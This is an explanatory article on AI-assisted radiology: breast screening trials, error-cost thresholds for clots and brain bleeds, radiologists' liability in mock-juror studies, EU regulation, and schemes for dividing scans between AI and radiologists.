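Radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI without calling back more women. The share of callbacks that led to a cancer diagnosis rose from 14.9% to 17.9%, which means about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI, a randomised trial, because PRAIM's 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI. They might have used it more often for mammograms that already looked suspicious, which would inflate the AI group's detection rate. Or the radiologists who liked the AI may have been better readers. Still, both studies found a higher cancer detection rate with AI.

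In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. The AI then acted as an additional reader that could send a case to arbitration for another review. This saved no work, but it found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading alone. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, a company that develops medical AI, and the clinical partners included a screening provider in Hungary.

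### Why screening can gain when a reader experiment finds nothing

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found no average benefit from showing radiologists an AI's predictions, while in the MASAI trial, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than screening without it. These results are compatible because the two studies used AI differently.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI could help only if radiologists combined its probability with their own judgement, which they did badly. Part of the benefit in MASAI didn't depend on this, because a fixed rule based on the risk score determined who got a second reader, so no radiologist had to decide how much weight to give the score. Similarly, in the arbitration system, a flag from the AI led to another review even if the first two radiologists had seen nothing wrong.

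Double reading also leaves a lot of room for improvement, because nearly all of the readings are of healthy women. A score that ranks mammograms even moderately well can remove thousands of second readings with little risk and let radiologists give suspicious mammograms more attention. The danger is that a woman whose cancer gets a low score loses both her second reader and the AI's marks. This may have happened to some women in MASAI, but not often enough to push interval cancers above the trial's limit.

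The type of case may matter too. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists improved when the AI gave a probability close to zero and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Most screening images are normal, so a good AI should give far more probabilities close to zero. The Swedish and German radiologists also used their systems for many months and had newer software than the radiologists in the experiment.

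Using AI on real patients isn't enough to produce a gain. When American clinics added the older mammography software's marks to their existing process, radiologists became no more accurate. The clot detector also left the process almost unchanged, because its alerts came after the radiologist had opened the scan. These cases don't establish that changing the workflow is what matters, because modern mammography software is also much better than the 1998 version. No trial has compared the old workflow with a redesigned one using modern software in both.

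A workflow that relies on risk scores also depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect any woman's care. On 115,973 older mammograms, the AI had found more cancers than the first radiologist, with a sensitivity of 54.1% compared with 43.7%. (Both figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.) But the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. In a live screening programme, an unnoticed shift like this would change which women get a second reader.

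## What does an error cost, and who is held responsible?

When a hospital sets the threshold for its software, it chooses how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed finding. The right number depends on how much harm each error does, which varies between diseases and between patients with the same disease. If a patient sues, a jury may also consider whether the radiologist agreed with the AI.

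### Blood clots in the lung

A patient whose pulmonary embolism goes unreported may get no blood thinners. More than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated properly, so a missed clot adds roughly 20 percentage points to the risk of death. A false alarm exposes a patient to unnecessary blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

Suppose that the requesting doctor treats every patient with a reported clot. The radiologist should then report a possible clot only if it is likely enough that treatment would save more lives than it takes. Suppose also that blood thinners kill 1 in 100 patients who take them needlessly. This figure is only for illustration, because the real risk depends on the patient and the length of treatment. If 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of a clot, about 100 have one. Treating all 1,000 would save 20 of those 100 but kill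 9 of the others, so the radiologist should report the clots. If the chance were 3%, treatment would save 6 patients and kill nearly 10.

The break-even point between these two cases is:

*threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)*

| Added risk of death from a missed clot | Added risk of death from needless treatment | Report a clot if its probability is above |
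|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 point | 4.8% |
| 20 points | 2 points | 9.1% |
| 2 points | 1 point | 33.3% |

The last row might describe a tiny clot that would probably dissolve without treatment. The 20-point figure is also rough, because Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take the two death rates from publications ten years apart, and the untreated patients may have differed from the treated ones in other ways.

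### Bleeding in the brain

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and a drug called t-PA can dissolve it. But some patients with the same symptoms have a bleed, which t-PA would make worse, so doctors order a CT scan first.

A false alarm does much more harm here than in most other situations, because the patient may lose their chance of treatment. *Medicolegal Considerations with Intravenous Tissue Plasminogen Activator in Stroke* describes a randomised trial in which patients got either t-PA or a placebo within three hours of a stroke. After three months, the share with little or no disability was 12 percentage points higher in the t-PA group. So if false alarms stopped 100 such patients from getting the drug, about 12 would have a disability they could have avoided. The drug only works in the first few hours, which leaves little time to correct the mistake.

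A missed bleed is worse for the individual patient than a false alarm, but researchers can't ethically measure how much worse by giving t-PA to people with a known bleed. We can still work out a limit from the most extreme case, in which a miss turns a certain recovery into a certain disability. That would be a loss of 100 percentage points, compared with 12 for a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 12 ÷ 112, or about 11%. The threshold would be higher if a miss did less harm, and could be lower if we count death as worse than disability.

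A patient with a sudden headache and no signs of a stroke wouldn't be given the clot-dissolving drug t-PA anyway, so a false alarm mostly means more tests and perhaps a night in hospital. The radiologist should therefore report a possible bleed at a lower probability than for a patient with signs of a stroke, who could miss out on t-PA because of a false alarm. Software that analyzes only the image would apply the same threshold to both patients.

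*Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites a study of patients admitted with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. Doctors had missed the bleed in 5.4% of these patients during an earlier emergency department visit. Some of those doctors may not have ordered a scan, so the 5.4% isn't an error rate for radiologists.

### Breast cancer

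The harm from a missed breast cancer can take years to appear and is harder to measure. Some missed cancers are diagnosed before the next screening, as interval cancers, while others grow so slowly that the next screening still finds them in time. A false alarm usually leads to more imaging, sometimes a biopsy, and days or weeks of worry. It is much less serious than missing a dangerous cancer, but it happens to far more women.

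Screening programmes make this trade-off very differently. In the American study by DeepHealth, general radiologists without AI called back more than 20 healthy women for every cancer they found. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists without AI called back about 6. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason for the difference. Others may be that many American women have a mammogram every year, which leaves fewer new cancers to find each time, and that two radiologists read every mammogram in the German study.

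### Forty million errors a year?

In 2026, El Espectador repeated a common claim that radiologists make errors in 3–5% of examinations, or about 40 million a year worldwide. The 40 million figure is an extrapolation rather than a count. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gets it by applying a 4% error rate to an estimated one billion examinations a year, and credits the estimate to *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015).

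*Radiologic errors, past, present and future* (Berlin, 2014) describes the studies behind the percentage. Researchers who reviewed readings at six community hospitals found errors in 4.4%. A test of a peer-review system, covering more than 250 radiologists and 20,000 examinations, found an error rate of 3% to 3.5%. In a third study, 26 radiologists read 6,703 cases with an error rate of 3.48%.

Berlin also gives a much higher error rate, about 30%, for studies that include only abnormal images. He explains the gap with an example from Henry Garland, a radiologist who measured his profession's errors in the 1950s. Suppose that 10 of 100 X-rays are abnormal, and a radiologist misses 3 of them and raises 2 false alarms. The radiologist has made 5 errors in 100 readings, or 5%, but has missed 30% of the abnormal X-rays. The 3–5% figure is low mainly because most scans are normal and easy to get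 right.

The total also depends on what counts as an error. In the Nottingham audit of on-call reports, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the residents' reports, and Dean and colleagues classed 1.8% of the reports as having a major discrepancy. At these rates, a billion examinations would produce 145 million errors if every disagreement counted, or 18 million if only major discrepancies did. The audit covered residents on night duty at one hospital trust, so neither figure is a sensible estimate for the world.

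None of these figures measures harm. Berlin points out that most errors are either corrected quickly or make no difference to the patient's health, so 40 million should not be treated as the number of patients better software could help.

A count of one dangerous type of error, such as missed brain bleeds, would be more useful. HealthExec describes a study in which Rao and colleagues ran detection software on more than 5,500 CT scans that radiologists or trainees had read as showing no brain bleed. The software flagged 28 scans, and three specialists agreed that 16 of them showed a bleed. The original readers had therefore missed a bleed in about 0.3% of the scans, not counting any that the software also missed.

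### One program in many hospitals

A radiologist at another hospital may notice something on a scan that the first radiologist missed, but a second copy of the same software will normally give the same answer as the first, so running it adds nothing.

The software may also fail on a whole category of scans. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the medical director for AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told El Espectador that doctors should know, for example, if a tool gives wrong results on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. Every hospital using that tool would have the same problem, and a software update could introduce a new weakness at all of them at once.

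Any single hospital might struggle to notice such a weakness. Suppose that 50 hospitals use the same software, and each sees 20 patients a year with an unusual type of bleed. The software misses 10% of these bleeds, and an update raises this to 20%. Across all the hospitals, the software now misses 200 bleeds a year instead of 100. But at a typical hospital, the number rises only from 2 to 4, which could easily be bad luck. Somebody would have to combine the results from many hospitals to discover the problem.

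These are only the software's errors, and radiologists may catch many of them. Radiologists' errors aren't fully independent either. Berlin describes "alliterative errors", in which a radiologist repeats a mistake from a colleague's earlier report. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a review of 1,269 errors at an American military hospital, in which 6% came from uncritical reliance on an earlier report. Sharing software also lets the manufacturer correct a known fault in every hospital with one update.

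### Why there is so little documented harm

There are few well-documented cases of radiology AI harming a patient. This is only weak evidence that the software is safe, because most of the harm it could do would be hard to recognise.

If the AI and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the report is normal and the hospital has no reason to investigate. When the tumour is found years later, staff can connect the miss with the AI only if the hospital has kept the AI's output. They may also record the miss as the radiologist's error, since the radiologist signed the report. They may see no software fault to report, because no manufacturer promises that its software will find every tumour.

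Harm from false alarms can be even less visible. A patient who takes blood thinners for a clot they never had will usually be fine afterwards, so the treatment will seem to have worked.

Even a complete incident report couldn't show whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without AI. To answer that, researchers have to compare groups of patients, as the Swedish screening trial did. Lunde found that studies of patient outcomes are very rare.

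Lawsuits don't provide much information either. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle outside the public record, and that cases that go to court take years. Claims can also lag behind new technology. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over a CT scan came eight years after CT arrived, and the first over an MRI scan came four years after MRI did, according to data that Berlin collected.

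### How mock jurors assign blame

With so few public cases, researchers have turned to invented ones. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with made-up AI results, also led a 2025 study in which 1,334 members of the public judged a radiologist in a fictional lawsuit. Some read about a missed brain bleed and others about a missed cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family:

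| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed more often if the AI had found it. If the AI had missed it too, they blamed the radiologist about as often as when no AI was used. Learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient, though the effect was smaller in the cancer case.

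In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". Still, some extra blame may be reasonable when a radiologist overlooks a bleed after an AI warning, because the warning improved their chance of finding it.

The leniency after hearing the 50% figure is also questionable. If half of the AI's flags are right, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist looks at it. That is far above the threshold of about 11% calculated for a stroke patient, so the radiologist would need strong evidence from the image to dismiss the flag.

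### Does reading the scan twice help?

In March 2026, the same research group published a study in *Nature Health* on whether a radiologist's way of working affects the blame they receive. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the study's fictional case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets t-PA, which makes the bleed worse and causes permanent brain damage.

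The 282 participants first read that a radiologist must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

Among participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 (74.7%) thought the radiologist had breached their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told that the radiologist had read it twice. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Penn State describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the increase calculated from the published numbers is 41%.

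The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study for the same kind of case without AI. So reading twice seems to have removed the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, but left the radiologist about as likely to be blamed as without AI. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of participants.

We don't know why the second reading helped. The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, which doesn't fit the suggestion in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. Participants may have valued an opinion formed before the AI's result, or just given credit for extra effort. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result, could have separated these two explanations.

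Reading every scan twice also takes time. This study tested only whether doing so looks more careful to the public, not whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

These percentages may not predict real verdicts, because the participants read a short description and answered individually, while jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and must reach a decision together. Jurors also have to decide whether the radiologist's mistake caused the injury. A brain bleed after treatment with t-PA doesn't prove that the radiologist missed one beforehand, because the drug itself raises the risk. In the t-PA trial, 6.4% of patients who got the drug had a brain bleed with symptoms within 36 hours, compared with 0.6% of those on placebo.

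The comparisons between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to versions. These comparisons may also matter outside court, since lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do.

### The pressure to agree

Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, thinks the results give radiologists a reason to accept the AI's flags even when they doubt them. He said in Penn State's statement, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

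Suppose the AI flags a scan that the radiologist thinks is probably normal. If the radiologist accepts the flag and it is wrong, the patient has unnecessary tests or treatment but may never learn of the mistake. If the radiologist rejects the flag and it is right, a jury may blame them more than if there had been no AI. Accepting the flag is therefore safer for the radiologist, but most of the burden falls on patients and whoever pays for their care.

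By the threshold formula, a radiologist who considers a miss as bad as 10 false alarms should report a finding once its probability reaches about 9%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold drops to about 5%.

The legal pressure applies mainly when the AI flags an abnormality. When the radiologist and the AI both missed it, mock jurors were not clearly harsher or more lenient than when no AI was used. So there is no sign that using AI gives radiologists an extra legal reason to search for what it missed.

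Neither study observed radiologists, so we don't know how strongly they feel this pressure. In Bernstein's earlier experiment, unnecessary scans fell slightly when radiologists expected the AI's result to be deleted, which is consistent with this pressure.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate might reduce the pressure, but a figure from the manufacturer's test may not apply to a hospital where the disease is rarer or more common.

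### Who answers in law?

In the United States, the radiologist who signs the report is the most obvious person to sue. A mistake alone doesn't make them liable. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which explained that liability depends on whether the radiologist used reasonable skill and care. The court accepted that a careful radiologist can miss an abnormality that is obvious in hindsight.

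This distinction is difficult to apply once everyone knows where the abnormality is. In one study, reviewers looked at earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they did. An expert witness who knows the outcome can easily overestimate how visible a cancer was. An AI flag is relevant evidence because the software produced it before anyone knew the outcome, so it is free of this bias. Jurors would still need to know how often such flags are wrong.

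A patient may also have a claim against the hospital, which can be responsible for its employees' mistakes and for its own failure to test software or train staff. A patient suing the manufacturer would usually have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult when it is meant to assist a radiologist and the manufacturer discloses that the software misses some disease. American courts have largely not settled how to divide responsibility among the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer.

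Liability in Europe is also unclear. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which discusses Romanian practice, says it is hard to establish responsibility for a wrong diagnosis when several people contributed to it with AI. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that courts had seemed reluctant to hold healthcare AI developers liable. National law still decides most malpractice claims in the European Union. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product, so patients may find it easier to claim against a manufacturer.

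The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them, but it doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient. It classifies a medical device as high-risk if it contains or consists of AI and needs approval from an independent assessor. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* says this covers most diagnostic imaging software. The Act's requirements add to the existing rules for medical devices.

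One of these requirements is human oversight. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties may help more with false alarms, which a radiologist can check, than with abnormalities the AI misses.

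The oversight duty doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same date.

The duty could still change before then. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the medical device rules already give equal or better protection, so that the matching parts of the AI Act no longer apply in full. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would go further, making the device rules the main framework and limiting how far the AI Act applies.

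## Which cases should go to the radiologist, to the AI or to both?

A hospital can use its detection software differently on different scans. The software could decide some scans alone, a radiologist could read others without seeing its output, and the two could read the rest together. Researchers call the choice of who handles each scan delegation. The best option for a scan depends on how often each option leads to errors on similar scans, how serious those errors are, and how valuable the radiologist's time is.

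### Putting a price on each option

Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their chest X-ray experiment to work out the cheapest option for each case. They add up two costs:

*cost per case = expected errors × cost of a missed finding + cost of the radiologist's time*

The AI analyzes every X-ray before anyone looks at it, at no extra cost, and its predicted probability determines whether the case goes to a radiologist, the AI or both. A radiologist costs $10 per patient with or without AI, which is roughly what the researchers paid. A false alarm typically counts as half as bad as a missed finding, a ratio the researchers inferred from the radiologists' choices about when to recommend follow-up.

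Suppose that a missed finding costs $1,000. With invented error rates, the calculation for two kinds of X-ray might look like this:

| AI's probability of disease | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 errors per 100 cases: $20 per case | 3 errors: $40 | 2.5 errors: $35 |
| 40% | 30 errors per 100 cases: $300 per case | 20 errors: $210 | 23 errors: $240 |

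The AI should assess the X-rays in the top row, and a radiologist should read those in the bottom row without seeing the AI's prediction. If a missed finding cost only $100, the AI and the unassisted radiologist would each cost $30 in the bottom row, because the radiologist's better judgement would save only enough to cover the fee.

### Why the radiologist with AI is rarely the best choice

The pattern is similar in the real data. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. At $100, a radiologist would have to prevent one missed finding in every ten cases to cover the cost of $10 per case. As the cost of a miss rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%. In most of those cases, the radiologist should work without the AI.

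When the AI puts the probability of an abnormality close to zero, the AI alone is more accurate than a radiologist who sees its prediction, and it takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do best without seeing its prediction.

Delegation could save a lot of work without adding errors. Radiologists working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient, and their errors were equivalent to about 12 missed findings per 100 cases. The delegation policy with the fewest errors improves on that error rate and saves $4.90 of the $10 cost per patient.

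If radiologists correctly combined their own opinion with the AI's, instead of double counting the evidence, more information would never make them do worse. There would then be no reason to hide the AI's prediction from them. If a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because radiologists would only confirm its decision in those cases. Radiologists with AI would read the rest. Training that fixed the double counting would therefore change how cases should be assigned, as well as how well radiologists read them.

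The calculation uses the radiologists' measured accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the estimated weights b and d. But it treats one finding at a time, while a real chest X-ray can show many. It also gives false alarms much more weight than a hospital would if a miss could be fatal. And it describes an average radiologist, but 48% of the participants were more accurate with the AI than without it, so hiding the AI's prediction from them could be a mistake.

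An experiment outside medicine suggests that hiding the AI's prediction may not matter much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts online with an AI. Under the best policy, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing which cases to automate, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

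### Decision referral in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, designed a system that divides mammograms between the AI and a radiologist. They call it decision referral, and it works in four steps:

1. The AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show cancer.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the system fills in a normal report for the radiologist to accept.
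3. The radiologist reads all the other mammograms without seeing the AI's assessment.
4. If the score is above an upper threshold but the radiologist has graded the mammogram as negative or benign, a warning appears and the radiologist can reconsider.

The researchers used old mammograms to set both thresholds. In their main version, 97% of the cancers scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of the healthy women scored below the upper one. They then tested the system on mammograms from two German screening sites that were not involved in its development. These included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations.

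| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologists overall, but it improved on their results when it decided only the cases it was confident about. It also filled in normal reports for 63% of the examinations. With more cautious thresholds, it found 93.3% of the cancers, but it filled in only 44.5% of the reports and its specificity fell to 91.0%.

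These results come from a simulation, in which Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report and every warning. Real radiologists would probably reject some correct warnings, as radiologists in the American hospitals did with some correct blood clot flags. They might also catch a few of the cancers in cases the AI reported as normal.

The test set also contained only cancers found at screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram. It had no interval cancers, so the simulation can't show whether the system would find cancers that both radiologists miss. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the AI, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

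PRAIM, the large German study in which radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI, has since tested the system on real patients. It used Vara's software with both the normal label and the warning. The result supports the approach, though less strongly because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Two radiologists were still responsible for every examination, so PRAIM didn't test what happens when no radiologist reads the images.

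### CoDoC: learning whom to trust

Decision referral depends on how confident the AI is. A score of 0.3 may justify asking a radiologist, but only if radiologists do better than the AI on mammograms with that score. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases at which scores radiologists do better. Most of the team worked at Google or its AI lab DeepMind, and the paper's final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

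CoDoC is a small program that sits on top of an existing diagnostic AI. It never sees the image. To set it up, a hospital needs three facts about each of its past cases: the AI's score, the clinician's verdict and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC then works as follows:

1. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score.
2. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores, because very few patients with the disease will have any particular score.
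3. The hospital chooses how much weight to give missed disease compared with false alarms.
4. For a new patient, CoDoC looks up the AI's score. If the AI has the better record at that score, its verdict stands. Otherwise a clinician reads the scan without AI.

Suppose that in 100 past cases with scores around 0.3, the AI was right in 70 and the clinicians were right in 85. If false positives and false negatives matter equally, CoDoC would send new cases with similar scores to a clinician. Without smoothing, one or two unusual cancers could shift the boundary a long way.

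The researchers trained CoDoC on 12,169 British screening cases, 243 of them with cancer. They tested it on another 25,856 women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, with double reading of the cases it passes on | 68.3% | 96.9% |
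| CoDoC, with one radiologist for the cases it passes on | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When two radiologists read each case that CoDoC passed to them, the system detected cancer as well as the usual process did, with fewer false alarms and 1.4 fewer readings per woman. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the reduction calculated from the percentages in the table is closer to 20%.

The claim for the version with one radiologist is less convincing. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one radiologist's workload. But its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, equivalent to missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers. They had decided to count a difference of up to 5 points as no worse, but a screening programme might well not accept that margin.

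CoDoC also can't help unless the AI's score indicates when a clinician would do better. The researchers tried it with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms by 5–15% with three of them, but the researchers showed that no rule based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement with the other two.

All of these tests used old cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical when it announced the work. Like the decision referral simulation, the tests assume that clinicians would read the cases they receive as well as they did when they read every case.

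### Should AI clear normal scans alone?

AI reduces radiologists' workload most when they don't have to read some scans at all. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 3D mammograms from Norway's screening programme. If radiologists had read only the mammograms with high AI scores, their reading workload would have fallen by about 70%, and screening would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists found.

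A programme that screens 10,000 women and finds 60 cancers with double reading would save 14,000 of its 20,000 readings and miss one or two of the cancers. At 30 seconds per reading, this would save nearly 120 hours of radiologists' time, which they could spend on women with suspicious mammograms. In the German data, a single radiologist missed about 13% of the cancers that two radiologists found together, so a loss of 2.7% is small by comparison. The AI might also make up for this loss by finding cancers that both radiologists overlook.

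But the 2.7% would add to whatever cancers radiologists miss among the remaining mammograms. The figure also comes from a retrospective study of one programme. A change of equipment or a software update could raise it without anyone noticing, because nobody would be reading the cleared scans. A hospital that lets AI clear scans would still need radiologists to read a random sample of them. The sample would have to be large, because at this rate 7,000 cleared mammograms might contain only one or two missed cancers.

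Screening mammography is also an unusually good candidate, because it looks for one disease in women without symptoms. A chest X-ray can show dozens of abnormalities. Software that correctly rules out a collapsed lung may not have checked for a broken rib, so an X-ray can be called normal only if the software has checked for everything a radiologist would report.

The best clinical evidence, from the Swedish MASAI trial, does not cover full automation. At least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram, and the AI's risk score only determined whether a second radiologist read it too. MASAI therefore supports going from two readers to one, which is a much smaller step than going from one to none. With one reader, the AI may still flag a cancer that the reader misses, but with no reader, nobody can correct the AI's mistakes.

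Regulators mostly assume that a doctor is involved. Agarwal and colleagues write that tools approved by the FDA for clinical decisions typically play a supporting role, but the article they cite is from 2020. American public insurance pays only when a physician does the final read. The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, which doesn't yet apply to medical devices, requires that people be able to override the software, but it doesn't require a doctor to look at every image.

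### Rare disease is easy to miss

Sending radiologists only the more suspicious scans could also change how well they read them. People miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. After hundreds of normal images, they probably stop each search sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting anything.

Using AI triage to remove normal scans would do little to solve this problem, according to a calculation by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Hall (2025), *Mammography Study*. About 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer. If the AI clears half of all mammograms, the share of women with cancer among the rest only doubles, to 0.8%.

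If 4 of 1,000 women have cancer and the AI clears 500 healthy women, the radiologist reads the other 500 mammograms, with 124 healthy women for each one with cancer instead of 249. The AI would have to clear 992 of the 996 healthy women to match the proportion in the Dutch eye-tracking study, where half the women had cancer. Cancer would therefore still be rare among the mammograms radiologists read after any realistic triage.

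The effect also weakens the case for a popular compromise, in which a radiologist quickly checks the scans that the AI considers normal. In decision referral, about 3% of cancers fall below the lower threshold and are reported as normal. In the programme with 10,000 women, that would be about 2 cancers among 6,300 normal reports. A radiologist would have to look for them in close to the worst conditions, staying alert through thousands of scans of healthy women that the AI has already reported as normal.

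Radiologists might also become more suspicious if they know that the AI sent them a scan because its prediction was uncertain. They could then find more cancers and raise more false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that delegation may change what radiologists expect and leave this for future work. Until researchers measure this effect, the accuracy figures in these simulations are best read as estimates for radiologists who don't know how the system chose their cases.

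### Reading before the AI or alongside it

If a radiologist and an AI both read a scan, the hospital still has to decide when to show the radiologist the AI's output. In the experiments described earlier, having readers assess scans before seeing the AI's output reduced the number of cancers missed overall but did little to stop them from adopting a wrong AI grade.

The order therefore matters most when the main danger is missing an abnormality, such as a small nodule in a large scan, and less when the abnormality is easy to see and the question is what it means.

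Having the AI available from the start takes less time. In the Dutch study, radiologists who used it this way became more accurate, with no clear difference in reading time. They could see the AI's overall category for each examination from the start, but Hall reports that they may have searched as usual before switching on the AI's marks, so reading first may partly explain this result.

A full second look takes more time. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), radiologists assessed brain scans alone and then again with AI in the same week. The unaided reading took 45.6 seconds on average and the reading with AI took 30.6, so doing both took about 76 seconds. The researchers present the shorter time with AI as a gain in efficiency, but the radiologists may have been faster partly because they had seen the scans before.

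Decision referral avoids most of this drawback. The radiologist forms a first opinion on every scan they read without the AI's assessment, and the system prompts a second look only if its assessment differs strongly from theirs. At the main threshold, no more than about 2% of healthy women's scans would trigger a warning, so the radiologist rarely has to look again. Mock jurors also seem to value the independent first opinion.

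A drawback is that the radiologist gets no help with the uncertain cases. Withholding the AI's predictions for these cases makes sense if seeing them makes radiologists perform worse, as in the chest X-ray experiment, but it would waste useful information if radiologists learned to interpret them.

### When the radiologist advises the AI

In all of these arrangements, either the AI or the radiologist makes the final decision, and the AI never receives the radiologist's opinion. Ruffle and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which the AI uses a radiologist's opinion to make the final decision.

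Doctors often inject a dye before an MRI scan of a brain tumour because it makes some tumours light up. The dye is unsuitable for some patients, such as those with an allergy or kidney disease. In an unusual task, eleven consultant radiologists in London each looked at 100 scans taken without the dye and predicted whether the tumour would light up. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. An AI trained on thousands of other patients also predicted whether each tumour would light up.

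| | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 69.8% | 79.8% | 51.5% |
| Radiologists with AI | 74.3% | 89.3% | 56.7% |
| AI alone | 82.4% | 92.0% | 72.7% |
| AI with radiologists' input | 84.1% | 91.0% | 77.9% |

Eight of the 11 radiologists did better with the AI, but the group as a whole still did much worse than the AI alone. The radiologists' input improved the AI's performance slightly, mostly by reducing false alarms.

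Ruffle and colleagues conclude that an AI supported by a radiologist brings the greatest benefit to patients, but the evidence for this is thin. With this support, the AI improved by only 1.7 percentage points, and the margins of error with and without it overlap widely. No AI consulted a radiologist during the study. The researchers combined the AI's and radiologists' answers afterwards with a formula, whose settings they chose on some of the cases and tested on others.

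The result still fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which a formula combined the two opinions better than the radiologists did.

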